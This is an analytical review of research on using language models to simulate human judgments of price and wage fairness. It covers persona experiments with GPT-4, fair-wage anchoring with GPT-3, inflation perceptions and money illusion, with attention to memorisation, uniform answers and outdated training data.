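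The comparison also needs a simpler baseline. In the six games used for calibration, always predicting that half the people would choose each option would have given a mean squared error of 0.074. This makes halving the error of a poor predictor a modest achievement, although the test used different games, so we can't conclude that an even split would have beaten the calibrated players there.

Horton and colleagues did not calibrate a mixture of personas for prices, and their political personas would be poorly suited to one. They report earlier work by Manning and Horton in which personas based on relevant theory improved predictions, while hobbies and favourite television shows did little. They also warn that short descriptions of social traits can produce caricatures, and "You are a libertarian" is a very short description.

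Basing the personas on the price-fairness surveys would follow that advice more closely. One persona could believe that a store may raise its price only to cover higher costs, another that a store may charge whatever customers will pay, and a third that any departure from the usual price is wrong. Researchers could fit the proportion of each persona to half of the 1986 vignettes and use those proportions to predict answers to the other half. The 2020 answers would need separate proportions because they came from different people.

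If a company can afford to ask some real customers, the paper suggests a safer method called prediction-powered inference. The model predicts the answers of a large group and of a smaller, representative group, whose members also answer the question themselves. The company then uses the average difference between the predictions and the real answers in the small group to correct the estimate for the large one. This removes the model's systematic error even if the model is bad, although a bad model saves little of the cost of asking people.

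### New wording and the same kind of price increase

Horton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have memorised both the 1986 study and other texts about what socialists or libertarians think of markets. They tested for this with three more sets of prompts, each giving about 2,400 answers.

The first set contains translations of the question into ten languages, including French, Greek, Mandarin and Arabic. For the second set, GPT-4 wrote ten new versions with a different product, place or event. In one, a bakery raises the price of a loaf from $15 to $20 on the morning before a major holiday. In others, a bookstore charges more for novels after an author announces a signing, and a convenience store charges more for sunscreen just before a heatwave. For the third set, GPT-4 wrote ten "adversarial" versions, meant to be as diverse as possible and to make people answer differently.

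The researchers then fitted a straight line to the ratings in each set:

| | Original | Translations | New versions | Adversarial versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate persona's rating | 2.86 | 2.35 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| Socialist, compared with moderate | −1.44 | −0.60 | −1.01 | −1.17 |
| Leftist | −1.38 | −0.54 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Liberal | −0.73 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Conservative | +0.31 | +0.01 | +0.42 | +0.52 |
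| Libertarian | +0.86 | +0.85 | +1.22 | +1.21 |
| Each extra dollar on the price | −0.006 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

In the translations, the moderate persona's rating is 2.35, about a third of the way from "unfair" to "acceptable". The socialist persona's rating is 0.60 lower, at 1.75, a quarter of the way from "unfair" to "very unfair". These are the line's values for a price increase of zero, and the average ratings over the four prices are slightly lower.

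The political order stayed almost the same in the new and adversarial versions, with the left-leaning personas the harshest and the libertarian the mildest. It partly changed in the translations, where the liberal persona was more lenient than both the moderate and the conservative. The researchers suggest that the labels mean different things outside English-speaking countries, and in much of Europe "liberal" does describe someone who favours free markets. A company that sells in several countries could not simply translate its personas.

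These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 had learned only one answer about snow shovels, but they are much weaker evidence that it can judge what makes a price increase fair. The bakery, the bookstore and the convenience store raise the same moral question as the hardware store, because each seller charges more when demand goes up and costs stay the same. None of the examples described in the paper includes a seller whose costs have gone up, even though that difference matters most under dual entitlement.

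The adversarial versions could have included a seller whose costs had risen. But the researchers looked mainly at whether the order of the personas would reverse, and a cost increase need not reverse it. Socialists might well remain stricter than libertarians about lettuce prices while both became more lenient. The moderate persona's rating is more informative. It was lower in the adversarial versions than in the original, so there is no sign that these versions made the price increases seem more justified on average.

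The order of the personas also cannot settle the other half of the worry about memorisation, which is whether the model has learned anything about fairness. A model that had learned from its training text only that socialists dislike price increases and libertarians defend them would give the same order for shovels, bread and sunscreen. To find out, researchers would have to keep the persona and the price fixed and change the reason for the increase. They could use the case of the grocer who pays 30 cents more for lettuce, or the auction whose proceeds go to UNICEF.

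Horton and colleagues argue that memorising is harmless if a model memorises principles it can apply to new problems. They compare a student who has learned the answer to one problem in game theory with one who has learned the definition of an equilibrium and can use it elsewhere. The comparison is fair, but a model that applies a theory can predict judgments only as well as the theory does, and dual entitlement does not explain every fairness judgment.

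They also point out that the models' answers in the dictator games differed from the published human results, so the models were not just repeating their training text. That argument holds for those games but not for the snow-shovel question, where several personas' answers agree with the published majority. In his draft, Horton checked more directly by asking GPT-3 what shares of people had chosen one option in four of the dictator games. It gave 59, 57, 43 and 16 per cent, when the correct figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52. Wrong answers like these suggest that a model cannot recite the results, though the results may still have influenced its choices.

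A survey conducted after a model's training text ends gives better protection against memorised answers. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, published by the Bank of England, used a GPT model whose training text stopped in September 2021, before the surge in British inflation. The model's simulated answers tracked the overall results of later household surveys at short horizons, and it could not have memorised those surveys because they did not yet exist. The snow-shovel results from 1986 and 2020 may be in the training text of a model trained today, so a convincing test needs new human answers or, as in the noodle experiment by Moon and colleagues, old ones that were never published.

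### What an extra dollar does to the rating

Raising the shovel's price from $16 to $100 lowers GPT-4's rating by 0.34 to 0.76 points (0.004 to 0.009 points per dollar), which is less than the one point that separates "acceptable" from "unfair". In the original version, changing the persona from moderate to liberal lowers the rating as much as adding about $120 to the price.

People in 2020 reacted much more strongly to price increases than GPT-4 does. On the same four-point scale, their average rating for a bottle of sanitizer fell by about one point, from 2.62 at a third above the usual price to 1.57 at a little over three times the usual price. Between the equivalent shovel prices, $20 and $50, GPT-4's rating falls by only 0.12 to 0.27 points, so the human response was roughly four to nine times as strong.

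Some of the difference comes from the design of the two studies. The 2020 participants judged all the prices one after another, which probably exaggerated the contrast, while GPT-4 judged each price separately. The socialist and leftist personas' ratings were already near the bottom of the scale and could not fall much further. Fitting a straight line through four prices, one of them $100, can also understate a steep fall in ratings among the lower prices. Even so, these ratings would be of little use to a seller who wants to know whether customers would tolerate $18 but not $25.

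GPT-4's disapproval may also jump at the first small price increase, even if it rises gradually after that. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and four language models could punish an unequal division of money at a cost to themselves. People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split changed from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, then stayed about as high up to 20 and 10. If GPT-4's left-leaning personas treat prices in the same way, most of their disapproval sets in between $15 and $16. Testing an unchanged price and increases of a few cents would show whether it does.

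### Uniform answers and exaggerated effects

In about half of the 24 combinations of persona and price, the answers were all identical. This problem was already known in text-davinci-003, the model Horton had used for his draft. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave that model the materials of 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, the answers to a key question hardly varied, which made the planned analysis impossible. The researchers call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer.

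One of the six was about whether to travel to a distant store for a discount on a cheap or an expensive item. Another was the trolley problem, about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In a follow-up test, changing the demographic details placed before a question did not change its "correct answer". Political labels clearly changed the answers about the shovel, perhaps because they are directly relevant to the subject, but they mostly replaced one uniform answer with another.

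The order of the options could affect the model's answers even more than its assigned persona. When Park and colleagues asked the model for its own political orientation, the answer was conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs, and liberal in 99.3 per cent when they reversed the order of the options. This makes it more plausible that the reversed answer list contributed to the conservative persona's changed answer about shovels.

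The model reproduced the original findings in three of the eight studies that Park and colleagues could analyse. A large project with human participants had reproduced four of the same eight. The model's effect sizes often differed greatly from the human ones. In one study, people judged a gift from a cheap category to be more generous than a more expensive gift from a costly category. The effect was 0.78 standard deviations in the human replication and 9.25 in the model's answers.

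Such numbers arise partly because the model's answers are so uniform. Researchers often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If a model's answers vary a third as much as people's, the same difference between averages produces an effect three times as large. Comparing the shares in percentage points is therefore safer for pricing decisions.

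Later models did better at reproducing the direction of effects. Cui, Li and Zhou's *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 experiments from five psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. All the experiments used written scenarios, as the price-fairness surveys did, and each repeat had as many simulated participants as the original study had people. Depending on the model, 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects had the same direction as in the original study and were again statistically significant. The same was true of 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Standardised effects were about two to three times as large as in people.

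The experiments came from articles published between 2015 and 2024, so memorisation is a possible explanation here too. Cui and colleagues think it unlikely because training text usually excludes full articles from subscription journals, GPT-4 could not give accurate information about these articles, and the models were given only one experimental condition at a time. Cui and colleagues also adapted the prompts for about a third of the studies because the models had missed an important detail, but the studies with unchanged prompts gave similar results.

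The models were much worse at predicting when something makes no difference. Where the original studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. The price-fairness surveys contain several findings of this kind. Dutch respondents, for example, hardly cared whether the umbrella shop was running out. A model with this fault could easily predict a difference there, and a company relying on it would then work to avoid a distinction that its customers don't make.

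Reproduction rates were also lower for socially sensitive subjects, including ethics. GPT-4 reproduced 76.8 per cent of main effects in studies without race as a variable and 41.5 per cent in studies with it. The overall rates may therefore be too high for a question about fairness, although the fairness of shovel prices is a much less sensitive subject than race.

In a smaller study, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) tried to use simulated participants to tell sound findings from unsound ones. They used 14 studies that other researchers had already repeated with people, nine of them successfully. The best model, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 score of 77 per cent. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a method finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If the successful studies count as the relevant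 cases, calling every study successful would score 78 per cent. With only 14 studies, five of them failures, the result does little to ease the concern about false effects.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested models from 2025 or 2026 on the 1986 vignettes as a set, with or without personas. The 2026 revision by Horton and colleagues still uses GPT-4, a 2023 model, for the snow-shovel question, although its hiring experiment used 43 models. Their software makes it easy to switch models, so such a study would take little effort. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) tested six newer models, but on scenarios from a 1997 survey about inflation.

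The closest recent evidence on fairness concerns the division of goods. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that models' judgments matched people's best when one person's share was extremely small or extremely large, which is also where people agreed most with each other. For shares in between, the models' standards of fairness were stricter than people's. The pattern held across personas, both for pirates dividing treasure and for refugees receiving relief supplies. If it extends to prices, newer models should predict people's judgments well for the shovel at $100 and less well for the cases that divided people, such as the factory that keeps its savings or the dealer who withdraws a discount.

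The researchers further trained two smaller models, Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B, on people's answers about these divisions, but this did not solve the problem. The models improved mainly by giving the most common human answer more often, and did not learn how the rest of the answers were distributed. The researchers suspect that the available collections of human judgments are too small, and the eight or so published percentages about shovels, lettuce and cars would be a far smaller collection.

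## GPT-3 and human respondents name a fair wage

The snow-shovel question includes the usual price, $15. A company that asks a model about one of its own prices may leave the usual price out, and the model then has to estimate it from training text that may be years old. A 2022 study gives some idea of how wrong that estimate could be. The study concerns wages, but a wage is the price of labour, and the 1986 respondents judged pay cuts by the same rule as price increases.

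In *The Minimum Wage as an Anchor*, Soatto (2022) asked people and GPT-3 to name a fair hourly wage in dollars. The people were US residents on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They read a job description, usually for a materials worker, which Soatto gives as the most common US job. Some also read that the minimum wage was a certain amount, from $5 to $100, or that there was none. About 100 people read each version. GPT-3 answered the same question many times at temperature 0.8.

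Soatto did the work while still at school and paid the $425 it cost from his savings. He wrote it up for a science competition and published it as a preprint, without peer review. His tables contain some oddities that a reviewer would probably have questioned, but they give enough detail to check his conclusions.

| Minimum wage stated | People, mean | People, median | GPT-3, mean | GPT-3, median | Gap between means |
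|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | $19.55 | $20 | $14.52 | $15 | $5.03 |
| "No minimum wage" | $19.59 | $19 | $8.38 | $15 | $11.21 |
| $5 | $15.24 | $15 | $8.59 | $10 | $6.65 |
| $7.50 | $15.34 | $15 | $8.62 | $7.50 | $6.72 |
| $10 | $17.39 | $16 | $10.69 | $10 | $6.70 |
| $15 | $19.01 | $18 | $14.80 | $15 | $4.21 |
| $20 | $24.86 | $24 | $18.16 | $20 | $6.70 |

### The pull of the minimum wage

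Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. People who read that the minimum wage was $5 named a fair wage $4.31 lower than people who read nothing about a minimum. The same minimum lowered GPT-3's answer by $5.93. Soatto argues that the low minimums are the best evidence of anchoring, because a legal minimum is no reason to think a lower wage is fair. That is mostly right, though a respondent could take a $5 minimum as a sign that the job is somewhere with a low cost of living. High minimums are harder to interpret, since people may name a higher wage because they want the employer to obey the law.

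As the stated minimum wage rose from $5 to $15, people's average answer rose by 38 cents for each extra dollar and GPT-3's by 62 cents. GPT-3 often repeated the stated minimum. Its median answer was exactly that amount at $7.50, $10, $15 and $20, while people's medians were always higher. People evidently think a fair wage is more than the legal minimum.

Newer models are not consistently more or less prone to anchoring than people. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4's answers moved by about 0.45 of the difference between anchors, compared with 0.61 for people. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that most models it tested were at or above the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6, and that reasoning models were the least affected. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), six models' answers moved by a median of 7 percentage points, compared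 with 20 in the classic human experiment, but the questions were different. If a company mentions a competitor's price in its prompt, the number will probably affect the model's answer, but it may not affect people by the same amount.

With minimums of $50 and $100, the human answers split into two groups. At $50, one group's answers centred on $58.20 and the other's on $22.16, slightly above the usual answer. The overall mean of $49.64 implies that about three quarters of people were in the higher group. Soatto reports that 62 per cent of people followed the anchor at $100 and 28 per cent stayed near realistic wages, which leaves 10 per cent unaccounted for. For GPT-3, 1 per cent of answers followed the anchor and 99 per cent stayed near realistic wages.

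Soatto suggests that some respondents were lazy and copied the number, and that absurd minimum wages are rare in the text GPT-3 learned from. Confidence may also play a part, since *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong. But people who answered $100 may also have taken the question literally, since an employer in that imaginary country could not legally pay $20. If so, GPT-3 did not apply the question's premise, which would be a serious fault in a model used to judge prices nobody has charged before.

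### Why GPT-3's fair wage was too low

Soatto reports an average difference of $5.32 between GPT-3 and people. The differences in his table average $6.75, or $6.00 without the "no minimum wage" version, and he does not explain how he calculated $5.32.

In the "no minimum wage" version, GPT-3 sometimes concluded that, without a minimum, a fair wage would be $0. If 56 per cent of its answers were $15 and the rest were $0, the mean and median would match those in the table. The published standard deviation for this version, $0.57, is impossible for individual answers, because a mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation. Another of Soatto's tables gives a more believable standard deviation of $1.47 for GPT-3's answers to the basic question, which is still only about a quarter of the $5.39 for human answers.

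In the versions that state a minimum, part of the gap arises because GPT-3 tends to repeat that minimum. The version that mentions no minimum is therefore the best measure of GPT-3's own estimate of a fair wage. In that version, people's answers were $5.03, or 35 per cent, higher than the model's.

Soatto tentatively attributes the gap to GPT-3's having learned from old text. Inflation, campaigns for a higher minimum wage and more attention to inequality may all have raised people's idea of a fair wage since much of that text appeared. This is plausible, but if wages grew by 3 per cent a year, the wage figures in the text would have to be about ten years old to account for the whole 35 per cent gap alone. Models tend to lag behind their training text. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Meta's LLaMa2, whose text ran to September 2022, gave answers that best fitted the facts of 2019. If GPT-3's answer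 was four years out of date, wage growth of 3 per cent a year would explain a little over a third of the gap, and growth of 5 per cent about three fifths. A change in attitudes would have to explain the rest.

Another possibility is that GPT-3's answers reflected what the job pays, while people said what it ought to pay. Soatto found that hand labourers and material movers actually earned $14.58 an hour, 6 cents more than GPT-3's average answer. GPT-3 also sometimes justified its answer by quoting the median pay for the job. The official figure could have been a year or two old, so GPT-3 may still have relied on old text, but its answer was not obviously too low as an estimate of the going rate.

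The sample could also contribute. Prolific members earned about $10 to $12 an hour for answering this survey, and people who do low-paid work may name a higher fair wage than the general public would.

Researchers could separate the two main explanations by asking both people and the model for the usual wage as well as the fair one. If the model's fair wage is too low because its training text is old, its usual wage will also be too low. If the model gives the usual wage when asked for the fair one, its two answers will be nearly the same and its usual wage will be about right. Researchers could also state the current rate of pay in the prompt and see whether the gap closes.

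It is hard to draw firm conclusions from comparing models trained up to different dates, because the dates are uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's stated cutoff and April 2024 as the model's own answer, while its tests pointed to February 2023 and December 2024. Asking one model to answer as if it were an earlier year is also unreliable, because the models in *Fake Date Tests* (2026) could not consistently exclude information about later events when told to.

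### Later evidence on outdated figures

No later study appears to have asked a newer model the fair-wage question. The closest test of the old-text explanation is in the Bank of England paper *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, which makes the comparison missing from Soatto's study. A GPT model trained before the surge in British inflation was prompted to answer as British survey respondents of February 2023 and estimate how much prices had risen over the past year. Given no current figures, it estimated about 3 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent average for the decades before its training cutoff. The real respondents said 8.6 per cent.

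When the prompt included recent increases in the prices of food, energy and other goods, the model's average rose to between 9.4 and 10.8 per cent, depending on the temperature. The good match with household surveys therefore depended on telling the model about these increases. The example prompt in the paper gives no date, so 3 per cent is a reasonable guess, but a company could easily omit the date from its prompt too.

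A model trained on a lot of text about an inflation surge may keep predicting high inflation after the surge has ended. It could then be too tolerant of price increases, whereas a model trained on older text would be too strict. When GPT models were not given current figures, their inflation estimates rose by about 3 percentage points with each later year of release, even though actual inflation fell from 9.2 per cent in February 2023 to 3.8 per cent a year later.

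Stating the date in the prompt may not be enough to update a model's idea of a normal wage. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested a model's sense of the present by asking it for the current year and by checking whether it continued phrases such as "In 2024 there" with "was" or "is". A stated year changed the answer to the direct question in 94.6 per cent of cases, but shifted the verb tenses to match in only 1.7 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would change a model's idea of a normal wage as reliably as the direct answer or as rarely as the verb tenses. Giving the current wage or price in the prompt avoids the problem.

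Models can also look up the figures. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models web search and had them estimate sixteen US economic indicators, including consumer prices, before the official releases. Over six months, GPT-5 matched the consensus of professional economists on the study's overall score, although accuracy varied widely between indicators. The indicators did not include wages or judgments of fairness. Search can correct a model's estimate of what people pay, but it won't stop the model from treating the going rate as fair.

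Other studies report correlations, which give less information about whether a model's amounts are too high or too low. A model that set every price 25% too low would still have a perfect correlation. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) reports correlations above 0.7 between models' and people's expectations of what various items cost. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) found that the median salaries models offered for different occupations correlated strongly with US earnings.

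Models don't always name amounts that are too low, either. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) inferred from models' choices between travel options how much the models would pay for each feature. The amounts were generally higher than published human values. Some of those human values may be old, so inflation may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company can't correct for outdated training text by adding a fixed percentage to the model's answers.

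### "He" and "she"

Soatto's basic question referred to the worker as "they". At temperature zero, GPT-3's output for the fair wage was $15 with the pronoun changed to "he" and $12 with it changed to "she". About 25 minutes later, the same question with "he" also produced $12.

He suspects that OpenAI's interface had a step that detected sensitive attributes and evened out the answers. That seems unlikely, because further runs with "she" gave anything from $12 to $16, even though the temperature was still zero. The probabilities behind the answers implied averages of $14.64 for "he" and $13.74 for "she", and in the later run the average for "he" fell to $13.39, below "she". These averages suggest a simpler explanation, that $12 and $15 may have been nearly tied as the most probable answer, so a slight change could switch the model from one to the other. So few runs can't show that the model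 had a gender bias or that anyone removed one.

A far larger test did find a difference in current models. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

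The gender gap in the salaries a model gives seems to depend heavily on the task. When four models generated workers and their salaries for *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), the median difference between men and women in the same occupation was zero, compared with about $7,000 in official US figures. The average salary offers in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* differed by about 1 per cent or less. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except GPT-4 and Gemini gave women lower salaries on average. Advice on what to ask for may draw on a model's assumptions about what women want or can get, while an answer about fair pay doesn't have to. Born and colleagues did not ask what would be fair, so anyone who uses a model to judge pay should run each vignette with both a man's and a woman's name.

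## Six models of 2025 answer questions on inflation, pay and fairness

Whether a wage seems fair also depends on whether people think about the number of dollars or about what the dollars will buy. Money illusion is the habit of judging sums by their face value (nominal terms) rather than their purchasing power (real terms) when prices are changing. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) proposed in *Money Illusion* that people often think in both ways at once, and that this biases their judgments towards face value.

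Whether a model corrects for inflation matters for predicting fairness judgments because people object more to a loss in dollars than to an equal loss through inflation, as they did in the 1986 vignettes about pay. A model that always corrected for inflation would rate the two losses alike and so mispredict how employees react. It could make the same mistake about prices, since customers usually remember the reference transaction as a sum in dollars.

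### The questions and the answers

Ciganovic and colleagues gave seven problems from the 1997 article to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some problems have several versions, so the researchers count twelve scenarios, though they report thirteen sets of answers. Each model answered each scenario ten times, each time in a new chat, for a total of 60 answers per scenario. The researchers kept the original wording, prices and dates, and added only an instruction to answer in the requested format, because the models often didn't answer directly in early trials.

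The original respondents were mostly people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, and students at Princeton. A second set of human answers comes from *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?* (Mees and Franses, 2011). Mees and Franses translated the questions into Mandarin and put them to more than 400 people, either students at two Beijing universities or employees of the technology company Alibaba.

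In the salary problem, Ann and Barbara both start on $30,000. Ann gets a 2 per cent raise after a year without inflation, and Barbara gets a 5 per cent raise after a year with 4 per cent inflation. Barbara gains more dollars, but Ann gains more purchasing power. Separate groups of people said who was better off economically, who was happier and who was more likely to leave for another firm.

In the house problem, three men each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later. Adam sells for 23 per cent less, but all other prices have fallen by 25 per cent, so he gains slightly in real terms. Ben sells for 1 per cent less, with no inflation. Carl sells for 23 per cent more, but prices have risen by 25 per cent, so he loses slightly in real terms.

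In the wine problem, a bottle bought for $20 would now sell for $75, and the question is what it costs the owner to drink it. The usual answer in economics is $75, the money the owner gives up by not selling.

In the bookstore problem, Tom and Joe have just sold copies of the same book, Tom for $44 each and Joe for $45. Tom's store paid $20 a copy. Joe's store bought its copies a year later, when inflation had raised the price to $22. Tom's profit is larger in dollars, but the $20 his store paid was equivalent to $22 a year later, so Joe made the better deal.

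The pay-rise problem compares two small publishers. Ablex gives half its editors a 6 per cent raise and the other half 1 per cent in a year without inflation. Booklink gives raises of 15 and 10 per cent in a year with 9 per cent inflation, so its real raises are nearly the same as Ablex's.

| Question | Answer | US, 1990s | China, 2011 | Six models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is better off economically? | Ann | 71% | 82% | 98% |
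| Who is happier? | Ann | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| Who is more likely to leave? | Ann | 65% | 65% | 18% |
| Who made the best house deal? | Adam | 37% | 64% | 98% |
| What does drinking the wine cost? | $75 | 20% | 48% | 97% |
| Who made the better book deal? | Tom | 87% | 69% | 77% |
| Which firm has more morale problems? | Ablex | 49% | 51% | 60% |
| Which low-raise editor is more likely to leave? | Ablex's | 57% | 60% | 58% |

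The Chinese respondents chose from three answers to the wine question and the Americans from five, so those two figures are not strictly comparable.

### The distribution gap for morale and for wine

On the morale question, 49 per cent of Americans named Ablex, 8 per cent named Booklink and 43 per cent expected the same trouble at both. The models' figures were 60, 7 and 33 per cent. The distribution gap is half the sum of the differences (11, 1 and 10), or 11 points. The models did clearly better than guessing, which would have put a third of the answers on each option and given a gap of 25.

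On the wine question, 30 per cent of people said that drinking the bottle costs nothing, 18 per cent said $20, 7 per cent said $20 plus interest, 20 per cent said $75 and 25 per cent felt that they were saving $55. The models answered $75 in 97 per cent of cases and "nothing" in the other 3 per cent. Half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages is 77 points. An equal split over the five answers would have differed from the human answers by 15 points on the same measure.

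The age of the human data doesn't explain this. Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, asked 251 American adults the question more than two decades after the original survey, and only 25 per cent chose $75. The two human groups are 9 points apart, even though the original respondents were wine collectors and readers of a wine newsletter, while the models are still 72 points from the newer group.

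This miss matters for prices because the wine question involves the same idea as the 1986 question about a grocer who charged more for peanut butter already in stock. People judged the increase by what the grocer had paid for those jars, just as many wine owners value a bottle at what they paid for it or consider it already paid for. A model that values everything at its replacement cost could easily approve of the grocer's increase.

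### Social questions and calculations

Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models tend to correct for inflation in objective calculations but follow people more closely on social judgments and fairness. The house and wine questions fit the conclusion about calculations. The conclusion about social judgments fits the morale question and the question of which publisher's editor would leave, where the gap is 13 points.

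The models differed from people on whether Ann or Barbara would leave her job. In both the American and the Chinese survey, 65 per cent of people expected Ann to leave, because her raise looked smaller, while the models chose Barbara in 82 per cent of answers. The article's results section states that the models judged this question in real terms, but its conclusion lists their answers as human-like.

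The models may have done so much better on the editors because the real raises at the two publishers were almost equal, so correcting for inflation gave no reason to prefer either editor. With Ann and Barbara, the answer depended on whether raises were judged by purchasing power or face value, and the models mostly used purchasing power. If so, the models are least reliable in the cases where money illusion changes people's judgments.

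The happiness question also provides weak support. The models split 47 to 53, which was not significantly different from chance in the researchers' own test, while people leaned clearly towards Barbara. The gap between the models and people was only 11 points, but an even split would have given a gap of 14.

On some of the calculation problems, the models also answered more like people than the general reading suggests. In the bookstore problem, 77 per cent of the models' answers favoured Tom, as most people do, although he is the wrong choice after correcting for inflation. In another problem, a computer seller must agree now on terms for delivery in two years, either at a fixed $1,200 or at the market price at that time. Because costs rise with inflation, the market price protects the seller's real profit.

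When the contracts were described in terms of real profit, all 60 model answers chose the market price, compared with 81 per cent of Americans. When the description mentioned only dollar amounts, 60 per cent of model answers and 59 per cent of Americans chose it. Rewording the question moved the models by 40 points and people by 22. Cui and colleagues found that models similarly exaggerated effects in other experiments. A company that tests a price increase on models using only one description may be measuring their response to the wording rather than to the increase itself.

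The study's closest question to a price increase is about a leather armchair that goes from $400 to $500 while all pay and all other prices also rise by 25 per cent. The chair costs no more in real terms, but 38 per cent of Americans said they would be less likely to buy it. The models gave that answer 33 per cent of the time, which is a good prediction for Americans in the 1990s but a poor one for the Chinese respondents, 59 per cent of whom were less likely to buy. Mees and Franses doubt that this was money illusion, since most of their respondents were also less likely to sell a desk whose price had risen by the same amount. High inflation may have made them wary of buying or selling anything.

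None of the questions asks whether a price or wage is fair. The closest is the morale question, which asks only where trouble is more likely. The 1986 pair of pay changes would have been a more direct test.

### What sixty pooled answers can show

The researchers used the free chat versions of the models with default settings, as many people do. The temperature is therefore unknown, and the companies can change the underlying systems at any time, so nobody can be sure of repeating the experiment exactly.

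The article also reports only the combined answers of all six models. In 20 of the 60 answers (33 per cent), the model was less likely to buy the armchair. Those 20 could come from two models that always gave that answer and four that never did, or from all six giving it some of the time. In the first case, the human-looking spread would come from differences between companies' models, and a firm that used only one model would not get it. The statistical tests have a related weakness because they treat ten answers from one model as if they came from ten independent respondents.

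FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2021 replication of the study, which makes the age of the human data less of a problem. The choice of question about Ann and Barbara affected people's answers about as much as in 1997. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no effect) to 1, was 0.28 in the replication and 0.26 in the original. For the models it is 0.67, so their answers depended far more on which question they received.

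Some of the models' answers identified a scenario as a test of money illusion or named the 1997 study. Memorisation may have made the models look worse at predicting people's answers here, because a model that recognises a famous test of irrational thinking may be more likely to give the rational answer. Testing the models on new problems with the same structure would show how much of their correction for inflation depends on recognising the old ones.

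Perhaps most important for a company, the prompts called for the models' own answers rather than predictions about the people surveyed. The wine question, for example, was about which answer best captures "your feeling". A model that answers $75 may still be able to predict that few wine owners would choose that answer. Prompting models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each answer, as Hu and colleagues did with other surveys, would separate their predictions about people from their own judgments of what is correct.

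### Simulated British households

How much inflation people perceive may affect whether they accept it as an excuse for a higher price. In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, the economists Anesti, Hill and Joseph tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could predict those perceptions. For each real respondent to the Bank of England's household survey, they told the model to answer as a persona with the same sex, age group, income, housing, social class, education and region.

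Most prompts then gave recent price rises. In the February 2023 version, these were 17 per cent for food, 9.8 per cent for restaurants, 88 per cent for energy and 5 per cent for everything else. The model was asked how much prices had risen over the past year and chose from the survey's ranges, listed in shuffled order. The researchers used a November 2022 survey of 2,111 people to compare temperature settings, and a February 2023 survey of 4,472 people as the main test.

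Raising the temperature from zero to 1.5 brought the model's average closer to that of the real respondents. It also raised the standard deviation of the model's answers from 3.8 to 5.0 points, compared with 4.9 for people, but much of the extra spread came from simulated people who said that prices had fallen just after reading that food cost 17 per cent more. The correlation between each persona's answer and the real person's was 0.03 at temperature zero and −0.01 at 1.5, so the added randomness did not make the answers any better at showing who perceived high inflation.

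The model reproduced some differences between groups better. At temperature zero, its pattern across housing types and incomes was reasonably close to people's, but its pattern across ages was badly wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, people aged 55 to 64 put inflation 5.0 points higher than people aged 16 to 24, but the model's estimates for the older group were 0.4 points lower. Official figures suggest that the older group's own cost of living had risen slightly less. The model was therefore closer to the inflation these people faced than to their opinion of it. A seller with mostly older customers needs to know their opinion.

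The model did resemble people in one respect, by giving too much weight to food inflation. Food and restaurants make up 17 per cent of the official basket, so an extra point of inflation there should add 0.17 points to the total. It added about 0.68 points to the model's answer and roughly 0.3 points to people's answers in the Bank's surveys from before the inflation surge, so the effect on the model was about twice as large.

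The researchers also found that a training cutoff offers less protection against memorisation than it appears to. Later GPT models' inflation estimates drifted upward even among some models with the same official cutoff, September 2021, probably because their developer had introduced newer information in later rounds of training. The version used for the main experiment passed a set of questions about events after its cutoff.

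Even that version did not combine price changes into overall inflation consistently. Everything other than food, restaurants and energy makes up 79 per cent of the basket, yet the model's answer hardly changed as inflation in that part rose from 0 to 2 per cent. Above 2 per cent, the answer rose almost exactly in proportion. Higher food inflation also did not always produce a higher answer. Household budgets don't explain these patterns, and comparing averages with one survey would not have revealed them. The researchers found them by changing one price at a time over a wide range. A company could check a model's fairness judgments in the same way, by raising its own price in small steps.

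## Simulated individuals judge the fairness of added fees

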